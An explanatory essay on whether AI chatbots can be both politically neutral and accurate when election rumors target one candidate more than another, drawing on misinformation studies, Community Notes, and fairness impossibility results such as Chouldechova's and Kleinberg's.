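# Political neutrality and accuracy in AI models when rumors target one candidate

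## What is at issue when a rumor concerns only one candidate?

Companies that build AI chatbots want them to be politically neutral and accurate. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favoring some political viewpoints over others. A chatbot is accurate when what it tells people is true. On most political questions the two aims do not conflict. For example, a chatbot can explain both parties' tax plans correctly and at equal length. But the aims can conflict during an election, when more of the false or unproven stories are about one candidate than the other. An accurate chatbot will then spend more of its answers correcting or confirming claims about that candidate, and its record will look lopsided even if it applied the same rule to every claim.

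According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), people around the world ask Claude, the company's chatbot, about parties, candidates and issues at election time, and about when and where to vote.

### One race and three answers

Suppose two members of a city council, A and B, are running for mayor. In the last month of the campaign, twenty-five rumors spread, twenty about A and five about B. This imbalance could arise without anyone planning it, because A may have been in office longer or have enemies who post more.

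One rumor is that A voted to give a street-paving contract to a firm that A's brother owns. It began with an anonymous post. The council's public minutes and video of the meeting show A leaving the room before the vote. The firm did win the contract, and the company register does list A's brother as its owner. A voter who has seen the post asks a chatbot whether the story is true.

The chatbot could give one of three answers. The evidence answer would be that A did not vote on the contract, as the minutes and the recording show, though the winning firm does belong to A's brother. The disputed answer would be that A's role in the contract is disputed, and that A's supporters and critics give different accounts. The balancing answer would describe the vote correctly and then add, so as not to single A out, that B has faced claims about unpaid property tax. The tax story is one of the five rumors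 about B, and nobody has produced a document or a witness for it.

Every sentence in all three answers is literally true. People do dispute A's role, and B has faced claims about tax. A check for false sentences would pass all three answers, even though they would leave the voter with quite different beliefs.

### The basic terms, tried on the three answers

A *rumor* is a claim about a candidate that circulates before anyone has verified it and may turn out true or false. *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the research, uses this sense and treats it as a mistake to define a rumor as false. It adds that some rumors are never resolved. *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), a paper on disinformation, follows the French scholar Jean-Noël Kapferer in defining a rumor by its unofficial source. The political scientist Adam Berinsky uses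 the word more narrowly, calling political rumors "unfounded claims" in a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *Former RSF Visiting Scholar Adam Berinsky Discusses His Book*. That sense suits the stories he studied, such as the one that Barack Obama was born outside the United States, but it would settle the voter's question in advance. If "rumor" meant "falsehood", a chatbot could answer no without consulting the minutes, and it would still answer no after a rumor proved true. In the broader sense, the story about B's taxes is a rumor just as the story about A's vote is, so the balancing answer introduces a second claim that needs checking and leaves it unchecked.

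A *verdict* is the judgment an answer gives on a rumor, such as true, false, unproven or disputed. One rumor can need more than one verdict. The evidence answer, for example, gives "false" for the vote and "true" for the brother's ownership. "Disputed" means only that people disagree about a rumor, so it differs from "unproven," which describes the evidence. Somebody disputes nearly everything in a campaign, so a chatbot can accurately call almost any rumor disputed while telling the voter little about what the evidence shows.

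The balancing answer may raise doubts about B's taxes even though it gives no explicit verdict on them. In the Russell Sage Foundation interview, Berinsky describes politicians who ask whether an election was stolen without asserting that it was. "Just asking questions creates the uncertainty," he says. He counts people who are unsure about a rumor separately from those who believe or reject it, and he regards widespread uncertainty about whether an election was stolen as a bad outcome in itself. If he is right, mentioning B's taxes without giving a verdict can do damage even if nobody believes the claim.

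*Equal outcomes* is the requirement that verdicts, corrections or tone be the same for both candidates. Fisher and colleagues give an example, which they call "uniform neutrality": a chatbot asked how it feels about Donald Trump should express a sentiment similar to the one it expresses about Obama. This is easy to defend for a question about feelings, since no record could show that one reply is correct, but a record does exist for the paving contract.

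Equal outcomes can rarely be judged from a single answer, so one has to look at all the answers over the campaign. If voters ask about each rumor once, the evidence answers will contain four times as many verdicts on A as on B. How many of those are corrections will depend on each candidate's *base rate*, the share of the rumors about that candidate that are true. A chatbot that replies "disputed" every time gives both candidates the same verdict but tells voters almost nothing. The balancing answer evens out the mentions, but the chatbot would have to use each of B's five rumors four times to match A's twenty. Silence doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Fisher and colleagues point out that a system that refuses political questions from only one side becomes biased as a whole.

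*Equal standards* requires the same evidence to lead to the same verdict whichever candidate it concerns. Swapping the candidates' names tests whether the evidence answer meets this standard. If B's brother owned the firm and the minutes showed B leaving the room, the chatbot should clear B of voting in the same words and mention the brother just as readily. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality is hard to judge because nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent and the consequences of an action are uncertain. The swap requires knowing neither, because it only compares two answers.

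Applying equal standards does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a chatbot can apply a bad rule equally to both candidates. An answer that calls the rumor about A disputed passes the test if the chatbot would also call the mirror-image story about B disputed. The balancing answer does worse because it checks the claim about A against minutes and a recording but repeats the claim about B without checking it.

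*Calibration* is the match between how confident an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. A chatbot that calls a hundred rumors "almost certainly false" is well calibrated if about ninety-five of them are false, and overconfident if only seventy are. In the paving case, two separate records agree, which justifies a flat no. If the only evidence had been a denial from A's press office, a flat no would have been overconfident even if it was correct. It would have been better to say that A denies the story and nobody has produced evidence for it. The disputed answer is underconfident, because it makes the odds sound about even when they are not.

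Voters also sometimes ask questions that assume the rumor is true, such as "Why did A vote for the brother's firm?" A model that responds by offering reasons treats the rumor as certain without any evidence. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its written guidance for its models in August 2026 to clarify how they should handle false or unsupported premises like this one.

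*False balance* means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence favors one of them. Fisher and colleagues discuss it as "both-sidesism" and count it among the drawbacks of presenting every reasonable view. The "disputed" answer is a clear example because it treats an anonymous post as being as reliable as a recording. "Disputed" would be the right answer if the minutes had gone missing and two council members remembered the vote differently, and in that case it would be a mistake to answer with a confident "no".

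The balancing answer also creates false balance, though in a different way. It sets a documented fact about A, the brother's contract, beside an undocumented claim about B, as if both candidates had comparable things to explain. There is still a reason to mention B. Voters have to choose between two people, and twenty accurate answers about A, many with some awkward detail, may make A look worse than B only because more people gossip about A. But correcting that impression requires checked information about B, which an unchecked rumor does not provide.

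### Did it happen, and does it matter?

Whether A voted on the contract is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Two voters can agree on everything in the minutes and still disagree about whether a council member's brother should do business with the city at all, which is a question of value. One may think that leaving the room was the proper thing to do, while the other thinks the firm should never have bid. Both positions are legitimate, so a chatbot that declared one of them correct would be taking a side.

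The usual reasons for neutrality apply much better to the second question than to the first. Fisher and colleagues argue that neutrality respects people's freedom to make their own decisions, and that people can reasonably disagree because it is often hard to know which viewpoint is best. Nobody loses freedom by learning what the minutes record. Anthropic makes roughly the same distinction when it asks Claude to aim for factual accuracy on any topic and for several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

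People may disagree about an empirical question because the evidence is thin, or because many of them have not seen the evidence or do not want to accept it. Thin evidence calls for an uncertain answer, although one account is still right. Disagreement alone is a much weaker reason for doubt, and in a campaign the supporters of either candidate can create it whenever they want.

Many political rumors mix the question of what happened with the question of whether it was wrong. If the anonymous post had called the paving deal "corrupt", for example, it would have both alleged an act and condemned it. A useful answer reports that A did not vote, then separately explains that people disagree about whether a relative's firm should compete for city work. The voter may also want to know what the city's rules on conflicts of interest are, if it has any, which is another question of fact.

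The disputed answer treats the vote as a matter of opinion, although it is on record. The evidence answer could easily make the opposite mistake, because clearing someone of a vote can sound like clearing them altogether. If it ended with "so A did nothing wrong", it would present an opinion as a matter of record.

Fact and value are also harder to separate than they look in the example, because somebody has to choose which facts to include. Fisher and colleagues imagine a question about how much of a budget should go to schools. A chatbot that replies with the current share, 30%, has stated only a fact, yet a reader may take it as an endorsement of that figure. Mentioning that A's brother owns the paving firm raises the same problem, and A's supporters might prefer an answer without it. The argument for including it is that the voter asked about a deal between A and A's family, and this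 part of the story is true. Applying equal standards helps somewhat, because whatever the chatbot includes about A's brother, it should also include about B's brother in a similar case.

### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

The reply about the paving contract is generated by a language model, the part of a chatbot that produces text, rather than written in advance by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of work that shape a model's behavior. Developers first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes this material, typically by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. After weeks or months, the result is a base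 model with broad information about language and the world. Because the text contains both rumors and corrections, the model can learn to predict a sentence well whether or not the sentence is true.

*Post-training* follows pretraining and shapes how the model behaves toward users. Developers may train the model further on selected examples. They also use reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalizing those they do not. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend on whether the output is correct, because a computer can often check it. A rumor about a council member seldom allows such a check, so the reward has to rest on somebody's judgment of the answer. A rater who has never seen the council's minutes may well prefer an answer that calls the rumor disputed, because it sounds fair.

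Companies also write down the behavior they want. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave. The company uses the document in training, though it acknowledges that the model's behavior may not always match it. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, is part of a "chain of command" that also covers instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users.

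The model receives some of those instructions only after training, in a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions supplied before a conversation begins. Anthropic uses system prompts to give Claude explicit instructions on political neutrality in every Claude.ai conversation. A company can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model, and another firm building a chatbot on the same model can write its own. The same model might therefore give the evidence answer on one website and the disputed answer on another.

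Web search matters most for new rumors, because a model has no information about events after its training data end (its knowledge cutoff) unless something supplies it. Zubiaga and colleagues distinguish rumors that emerge with breaking news from those that circulate for years, such as the claim that Obama is a Muslim. A long-lived rumor will probably have left many traces in the training text, including rebuttals. The paving story is a few weeks old, so without search the chatbot has no information about it and should say so. With search, it may retrieve the council's minutes or forty copies of the anonymous post, and post-training will strongly influence which it relies on. The disputed answer can thus come from a reward for sounding fair, a system prompt that asks for both sides, or a search that never reached the council's website, and a voter who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

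## Are political rumors spread unevenly, and how can that be shown fairly?

In the invented race for mayor, twenty rumors were about A and five about B. Real campaigns can be that lopsided, but the best-known studies of political misinformation mostly measured which party's supporters pass false stories on, or which party's supporters a platform punishes for it. Neither measure shows which candidate the stories are about.

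In the paving rumor, A is the target. The people sharing the post may be B's supporters, or A's supporters complaining about it. If the platform suspends one of these accounts or puts a warning under the post, that sanction depends on the platform's rules as well as on what people posted. A chatbot's record depends most directly on targeting, but also on sharing, since voters ask about stories that have reached them.

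### Which candidates do false claims target?

Some of the clearest figures come from Germany's 2021 election. *Deutschlands Desinformations-Dilemma 2021* (2021), a report by the campaign group Avaaz, draws on more than 900 fact-checks by two news agencies and the newsroom Correctiv. Among the false claims about the three candidates for chancellor, 72% concerned Annalena Baerbock of the Greens and 28% Armin Laschet of the Christian Democrats. None concerned Olaf Scholz, the Social Democrat who went on to win. One false claim used a made-up quotation in which Baerbock called for an end to pet ownership. An accurate chatbot asked about these claims would have repeatedly corrected falsehoods about Baerbock but none about Scholz.

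The percentages are based on a few dozen claims at most, and new targets can appear within weeks. After floods hit Germany that summer, NewsGuard's *Misinformation Monitor* (2021) documented five false stories about the disaster, four of which targeted Laschet. The Greens were still the main target overall.

A false claim about a candidate can help that candidate. Tsek.ph's *Firehose of disinformation floods run-up to election* (2022) covers 685 fact-checks by an alliance of universities, media and civic groups during the Philippine presidential campaign. Of the false claims about Leni Robredo, 96% were negative, while 92% of those about Ferdinand Marcos Jr. were in his favor, such as the story that the singer Beyoncé supported him. In an earlier analysis by the alliance, published by VERA Files, nearly half of the election falsehoods referred to Robredo and a third to Marcos. If both sets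 of proportions held throughout the campaign, up to 48 of every hundred false claims attacked Robredo and fewer than 3 attacked Marcos, although 33 were about him. Correcting either an attack on Robredo or a flattering story about Marcos helps Robredo, so a chatbot could issue the same number of corrections about each candidate and still help only her.

Fact-checkers who cover the same election can disagree about who the main target was. For all of 2024, the Indian fact-checker BOOM (2024) counted about 56 false claims related to the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and 42 related to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Gandhi also came first in BOOM's report on that year's national election, with 24 of 307 fact-checks, 18 of them about smears. Logically Facts, another fact-checker, named Modi as the most targeted leader in the same election. Each may have described its own archive correctly, because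 with so few fact-checks about even the leading target, a few editorial choices about what to check could change the order.

*Harris target of more misinformation than Pence, data shows* (2020), an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, reports that misinformation made up more than 4% of the Twitter conversation about Kamala Harris and less than 1% of that about Mike Pence, her opponent in the U.S. vice-presidential race. The figures came from the media intelligence firm Zignal Labs. Nearly 300,000 mentions concerned the false claim that Harris was ineligible for office, which her birth certificate from Oakland, California, refutes. The count included some posts that debunked the rumors, so it measures how much people discussed them rather than how many believed them. The main claim about Pence was that he supported gay conversion therapy, and the only evidence the article gives against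 it is his repeated denials. Holding both candidates' rumors to the same standard of proof would require more evidence before calling that claim false.

Four years later, false stories circulated about both candidates for president. News Literacy Project's *Track the trends* (2024) describes videos of Harris slowed down to make her speech sound slurred, false attacks on Donald Trump's mental acuity, and doctored images of Trump's body, one popular with his critics and another with his supporters. Sometimes the source was the rival candidate. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'They're Eating the Pets' and FactCheck.org's Other Whoppers of 2024* lists an inaccurate claim by Trump that tied Harris to the misuse of disaster-relief funds.

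The most recent figures come from Brazil's 2026 campaign, though they cover AI-made material rather than rumors. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA* (2026) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva was the target of one in four such items before the official campaign, with his opponent Flávio Bolsonaro second. After the campaign began, the fact-checker Lupa counted more than 900 viral AI-edited items in two months. Caniato's *A enxurrada de deepfakes de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no primeiro turno* (2026) reports that the same two men were the main targets.

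### Who shares false stories, and whom do platforms sanction?

In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) gathered 156 false articles from the last three months of the race between Trump and Hillary Clinton, using the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and a BuzzFeed list of 21 popular fake stories. They then looked up how often people had shared each article on Facebook. They counted 115 articles favoring Trump, with 30.3 million shares, and 41 favoring Clinton, with 7.6 million. The ratio is 2.8 to 1 by article and 4 to 1 by share. Shares are probably the better predictor of what voters will ask a chatbot.

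The "Favoring Trump" category combines two kinds of story. One article claimed that the Pope had endorsed Trump, and another that an FBI agent linked to leaks of Clinton's emails had died in an apparent murder-suicide. The researchers coded both as pro-Trump, though only the second could count as an attack on Clinton. Their figures therefore show which side the stories helped, but not how many were about each candidate. They also left out rumors that did not begin as news articles, such as the anonymous post about A.

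The researchers offer three explanations for the tilt. More of the fakes in circulation may have leaned right, readers and fact-checking sites may have picked more right-leaning claims to check, or the fact-checkers' conclusions may have leaned left. The first explanation has some anecdotal support, because some people who wrote fakes for advertising money found that pro-Trump stories were in greater demand. But a database built from fact-checkers' lists cannot separate the three.

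The same uncertainty applies to sanctions. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half of them a Trump hashtag and half a Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. Politicians including JD Vance attribute such gaps to political bias, according to the libertarian magazine Reason, which assessed that claim in light of this study.

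*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) tests that explanation by looking at what each group had posted before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 news sites for trustworthiness, as did politically balanced groups of laypeople. By both sets of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. It had still shared far more of them when the sites were judged only by Republican laypeople. That is the most persuasive check, because Republicans have little reason to mark down sites that Republicans like.

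A platform that ignored party and suspended people for sharing unreliable news would therefore have suspended more of the Trump group. This does not prove that Twitter acted that way, and Mosleh accepts that the analysis cannot rule out bias. The researchers also estimated that accounts in the Trump group were more likely to be bots, which would be another reason for suspension unrelated to party. Different suspension rates are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that a platform judged the two groups by different rules.

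Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022), in *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, examined more than 260 million tweets about Covid-19 and concluded that conservatives both saw and shared more misinformation. However, the correlation between the political leaning of the sites people shared and the sites' reliability was weak, at about −0.2, so one accounts for only around 4% of the variation in the other. Hardliners on both the left and the right shared material that was less reliable than what they had seen.

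If Republicans share more false stories, that does not necessarily mean Democratic candidates are the targets of more of them, because people also share false stories that praise a candidate. The Philippine figures show how common such praise can be. It also appeared in the 2024 American campaign, where nearly 20% of a collection of 941 viral falsehoods exaggerated a candidate's popularity, according to the News Literacy Project's *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*.

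### How Community Notes tests the charge of bias

Critics of professional fact-checking say fact-checkers lean left and judge Republicans more harshly. In response to such complaints, X, formerly Twitter, and Meta both moved to Community Notes. On X, a volunteer can flag a post as potentially misleading and write a short note explaining why. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful or unhelpful. Publication requires agreement between people who usually disagree, so a majority is not enough. Meta's version has the same requirement, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. People on X now also ask chatbots to check posts.

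The method for finding this agreement is called a bridging algorithm. In its basic form, it predicts each rating from four parts:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm has no data on raters' party affiliation. It estimates their viewpoints from the ratings, by finding groups of people who tend to approve of the same notes. It then attributes as much of the rating pattern as it can to viewpoint, and a note is published only if its helpfulness score is still high after this adjustment.

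Suppose the overall average is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 for the left and +1 for the right. If 90% of left-leaning raters but only 10% of right-leaning ones call a note helpful, its slant is −0.4 and its helpfulness only 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 gives 0.9 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 gives 0.1 for the right. A second note, which 90% of the left and 70% of the right call helpful, has a slant of −0.1 and a helpfulness of 0.4. If left-leaning raters outnumber right-leaning ones by three to one, the first note would get 70% approval in a simple vote and might well be published. Its helpfulness score would still be 0.1, because having more raters on the left doesn't make those on the right any more likely to call the note helpful.

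Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used this feature to test the complaint about fact-checkers. They examined 218,382 English-language notes that volunteers wrote between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts that person followed. About 60% of the notes were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that raters from both sides found helpful, almost 70% were on posts by Republicans (13,658, against 5,911 on posts by Democrats). The study's main figure comes from these counts and is that 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats ended up with a helpful note.

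Posting volume does not seem to explain why Republican posts were flagged more often, because Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts. The researchers also considered whether Democrats might be overrepresented among the volunteers. If a surplus of Democratic volunteers had been flagging Republican posts indiscriminately, the requirement for cross-party agreement should have removed many of their notes and narrowed the gap, but the gap widened. Many notes did fail to meet the requirement, including those on Joe Biden's posts, where 13 out of 1,011 were rated helpful.

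The result counters the charge that the imbalance exists only because left-leaning professionals decide what is false, since it remained when people with opposing viewpoints had to accept each note. But the result is about who wrote the posts, not whom the posts targeted. A Republican's false post might have been about vaccines, the economy or a Republican candidate, and only 35% of the posts that drew notes were about politics.

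### Objections to the counts

The bridging algorithm can only score notes that somebody has written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that contributors tend to write notes on posts by people from the opposing party. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of the feature that lets users ask for a note, concludes that neither experts nor crowds can fully avoid political bias in choosing what to check.

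The study's numbers can be used to estimate how much the choice of who writes notes could affect the result. Volunteers wrote 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones. Raters found 10.4% of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.8% on Democratic posts, which is also a ratio of about 1.5. Republican posts therefore received about 2.3 times as many helpful notes. If the difference in the number of notes came entirely from who chose to write them, correcting for it would lower that ratio to about 1.5, still higher for Republican posts.

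Even the second ratio may partly reflect how good the notes were. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) cites earlier research that people on the left trust fact-checking more, and notes that the raters may be less politically diverse than the system assumes. If left-leaning volunteers also write better-sourced notes, more notes on Republican posts would pass even if the posts were no more misleading. This explanation is speculative, but the bridging requirement does not rule it out.

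The Columbia Journalism Review looked at almost two million Community Notes and reported that the vast majority were never displayed, many because raters who disagree on an issue could not reach a consensus. Some divisive falsehoods therefore get no correction. This is a more serious gap for anyone interested in candidates, because rumors about them are likely to be among the most divisive material on the platform, and Community Notes may be least informative about those rumors.

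The studies also differ in what they count as misinformation. Renault and colleagues treat a helpful note as a sign that the post was misleading, which is reasonable but doesn't show that a claim is false. Mosleh and colleagues rated whole websites, so a true story from a low-rated site counted against the person who shared it. This could matter a good deal, because when Allcott and Gentzkow checked a random sample of articles from 65 sites known for fake news, they classed just under 55% as false. Their own database of false stories was also imperfect. Snopes had checked 12 of the 21 articles on the BuzzFeed list and had rated one "unproven" and another a "mixture."

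Classifying posts by party is no easier. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) classified posts by their content instead of their author, and labeled 1,360 posts in its sample as right-leaning and 904 as left-leaning. The ratio, 1.5, is in the same direction as the 2.3 but much smaller. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the labeling, and Renault and colleagues used GPT-4o mini where their two main methods disagreed about an author's party. AI models therefore helped produce these counts, which matters if the counts are used to judge whether AI models are neutral.

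Most of this evidence comes from American users of a single platform, in a period when it changed owners and rules. The users in the main Twitter sample were also unusually political and do not represent voters in general. But Mosleh and colleagues found the same association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets, which included people from 16 countries. In Britain and Germany, conservative politicians linked to less reliable sources than liberal politicians did. David Rand, one of Mosleh's co-authors, said the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

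When the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into "tech censorship," Tech Policy Press published replies from researchers. One argued that conservatives face more moderation on platforms largely because they share more low-quality content. They may well share more of it, but that would not settle whether a chatbot has treated two candidates fairly, since a chatbot answers questions about candidates rather than moderating their supporters' posts.

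### What a fair count would require

A fairer count would start with rumors rather than fact-checks. Researchers could sample the claims people post about each candidate, or the questions voters ask chatbots, before anyone decides which ones deserve checking. Supporters of both candidates could add rumors the sample missed. For each rumor, the researchers would record who it is about, whether it attacks or flatters that person, and how many people saw it. A panel from both parties would then decide what the evidence supports, treating "unproven" and "false" as separate verdicts.

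The panel could be biased too, but researchers can test for that. For a survey after the 2016 election, Allcott and Gentzkow invented three damaging headlines that would fit either Clinton or Trump, and randomly assigned which version each person saw. They used the headlines to measure how often people "remember" stories that never circulated. Randomly swapping the candidates in the same way would show whether a panel applies equal standards to both.

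The sample would also have to include rumors that turn out to be true, because nobody can calculate a base rate without them. The nearest published figure is for statements by politicians rather than rumors about them. In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, Mosleh and Rand (2022) used PolitiFact's ratings to give 816 public figures and organizations a falsity score from 0 (entirely truthful statements) to 1 (entirely false ones). Each score depends on which statements PolitiFact chose to check. The studies described here provide no comparable figure for rumors about candidates, because they either started from claims already marked as false or misleading, or rated websites instead of claims.

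## Why can verdicts not be both equal and accurate when the facts differ?

The studies of political misinformation give no base rates for rumors about candidates, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose that during a campaign for mayor, 100 rumors circulate about candidate A and 20 about candidate B. Ten of the rumors about each candidate are true, which leaves 90 false ones about A and 10 about B. The base rate of true rumors is therefore 10% for A and 50% for B.

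### A perfect checker with a lopsided record

In a hypothetical race, 90 of the 100 rumors about candidate A are false, as are 10 of the 20 about candidate B. A chatbot that always knows whether a rumor is true will call 90% of the rumors about A false and 50% of those about B. It will issue nine times as many corrections about A as about B, although A attracted only five times as many rumors. If most of the rumors are attacks, someone who saw only the number of corrections might well conclude that the chatbot was protecting A.

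Suppose the developer requires equal outcomes, meaning the chatbot must call the same share of each candidate's rumors false. It can comply with the fewest errors by leaving its verdicts on A alone and raising B's share from 50% to 90%. The chatbot then calls 18 of B's 20 rumors false when only 10 are, so it wrongly rejects eight true rumors about B. Any other common share produces more errors. Each percentage point below 90% adds one error about A and removes only a fifth of an error about B.

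All eight errors concern B, so the chatbot is wrong about 80% of the true rumors about B, even though 93% of its 120 verdicts are right. If those rumors are damaging, the chatbot has cleared B of eight things that B did. The minimum number of errors is always the gap between the two shares multiplied by the number of rumors about the less-discussed candidate, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. With 100 rumors about each candidate, the same gap would produce at least 40 errors.

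Softening some verdicts to "unproven" would also make them inaccurate. If the chatbot called 50 of A's rumors false and the other 40 false ones "unproven", the share of rumors it called false would be 50% for both candidates, but it has the evidence that those 40 are false.

The developer might instead allow ten corrections for each candidate, but that would leave 80 false rumors about A uncorrected. Nor could the developer raise both totals to 90, because there are only 20 rumors about B.

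These errors would probably mislead people. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 Americans checked headlines with live chatbots. They changed their judgments to fit the chatbot's answer even when that answer was incorrect or inconclusive.

Facebook employees disagreed over the same choice. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes guidance from the company's Responsible AI team, which told engineers that a fair misinformation detector need not affect conservatives and liberals equally. If one side posts more misinformation, as judged by public consensus, the detector should flag more of that side's posts. The company's policy team took fairness to mean that a detector should not affect conservatives more than liberals. According to a former researcher,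 the policy team once blocked a detector that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, and demanded that its builders remove the difference in its effect on the two sides. "There's no point, then," the researcher told Hao. A spokesperson for the policy team denied that such cases formed a pattern and declined to discuss the retraining of misinformation models. The dispute was about who posts misinformation, while A and B are targets of it, but in both cases equal results require errors when the facts differ.

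Whether people regard unequal results as unfair may depend on what they know about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate imaginary cancer-detection models used on two racial groups. Participants preferred a joint model with equal accuracy for both groups when models trained on each group separately did equally well, or when they had no information about the separate models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate a joint model that kept the difference as fairer. The participants came largely from technical and university backgrounds, and the study concerned medicine rather than politics, but the result suggests that a company would be accused of bias if it published its correction totals without the number of false rumors behind them.

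### A checker that makes mistakes

Real chatbots make errors. Suppose one labels 90% of false rumors and 10% of true rumors as false, whichever candidate they concern.

| | Rumors about A | Rumors about B |
|---|---|---|
| False rumors it flags | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| True rumors it flags by mistake | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Flags that are wrong | 1 of 82 | 1 of 10 |
| Unflagged rumors that are false | 9 of 18 | 1 of 10 |

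This checker has the same error rates for both candidates, yet its flags are much less reliable for B because 90 of the rumors about A are false and only 10 are true, while B has ten of each. Half of the unflagged rumors about A are false, compared with one in ten of those about B. A voter who learned to trust the checker on stories about A would trust its flags on stories about B too much.

The same pattern caused a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the equality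 Northpointe defended led directly to the gap ProPublica found. The data recorded 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants as reoffending, and when the rates differ like this, ratings that are equally reliable for both groups must have different error rates for each.

Chouldechova's proof is a single equation. Applied to rumors, it reads:

share of true rumors wrongly flagged = q/(1 − q) × w/(1 − w) × c

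Here q is the share of a candidate's rumors that are false, w is the share of flags that are wrong, and c is the share of false rumors the checker catches. The right-hand side is 9 × 1/81 × 0.9 for A and 1 × 1/9 × 0.9 for B. Both equal 0.1, as expected. Because q differs between the candidates, the share of true rumors wrongly flagged would also have to differ if w and c were the same for both.

A developer therefore has to give up one of the three equalities. In the table, the checker's flags are not equally reliable for A and B. Suppose the developer instead requires one in ten flags to be wrong for both candidates. If the checker still catches 90% of the false rumors, it must flag nine of the ten true rumors about A. If it may flag only one of those ten, it can catch just 9 of A's 90 false rumors, which is no better than flagging at random. Improving B's flags to the one-in-ten error rate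 would avoid this problem, but it would require a much better checker, one that catches the same share of false rumors while wrongly flagging only one in 90 true rumors about B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give probabilities instead of flags. Suppose a chatbot states how likely each rumor is to be false. Their three conditions for fairness then become:

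- The probabilities are calibrated for each candidate separately.
- False rumors about A receive the same average probability as false rumors about B.
- True rumors about A receive the same average probability as true rumors about B.

All three conditions can hold only if the chatbot predicts perfectly or the two base rates are equal. Let y be the average probability of falsehood that the chatbot gives to false rumors, and x the average it gives to true ones. Suppose both averages are the same for A and B. Calibration requires the probabilities for each candidate's rumors to add up to the number that are false. For A, with 90 false rumors and 10 true ones, this means 90y + 10x = 90, so x = 9(1 − y). For B, with 10 of each, 10y + 10x = 10, so x = 1 − y. Both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means the chatbot is certain and correct about every rumor.

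The difference can be large. If the checker in the table reported calibrated probabilities, it would rate a flagged rumor about A 98.8% likely to be false and an unflagged one 50%. For B, the figures would be 90% and 10%. On average, true rumors about A would then be rated 55% likely to be false, and true rumors about B only 18%. If the rumors are damaging, A benefits from the many false ones, because they make the true ones harder to believe.

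Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can approximately meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their results hold regardless of how the probabilities are produced, so they also apply to human fact-checkers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a simulated population of 20,000, split into two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which no cutoff closed the gap in error rates.

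Perfect prediction is less far-fetched for rumors than for crime. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, but anyone can check the council's minutes to see whether A voted on the paving contract. The more rumors a chatbot can check against such records, the smaller the conflict over errors becomes. The verdicts will still differ, because a perfect checker would call 90% of the rumors about A false and 50% of those about B.

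### Choosing which equality to give up

The theorems do not settle which condition matters most, and philosophers disagree. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, while *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) questions whether fairness requires calibration. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the choice depends on how the prediction is used. Equal false positive rates matter for detention, where a false positive locks up someone who would not have offended, while calibration matters for a medical score that a physician compares with a single cutoff. A voter reading "very likely false" is in much the same position as the physician and needs the phrase to mean the same thing for both candidates.

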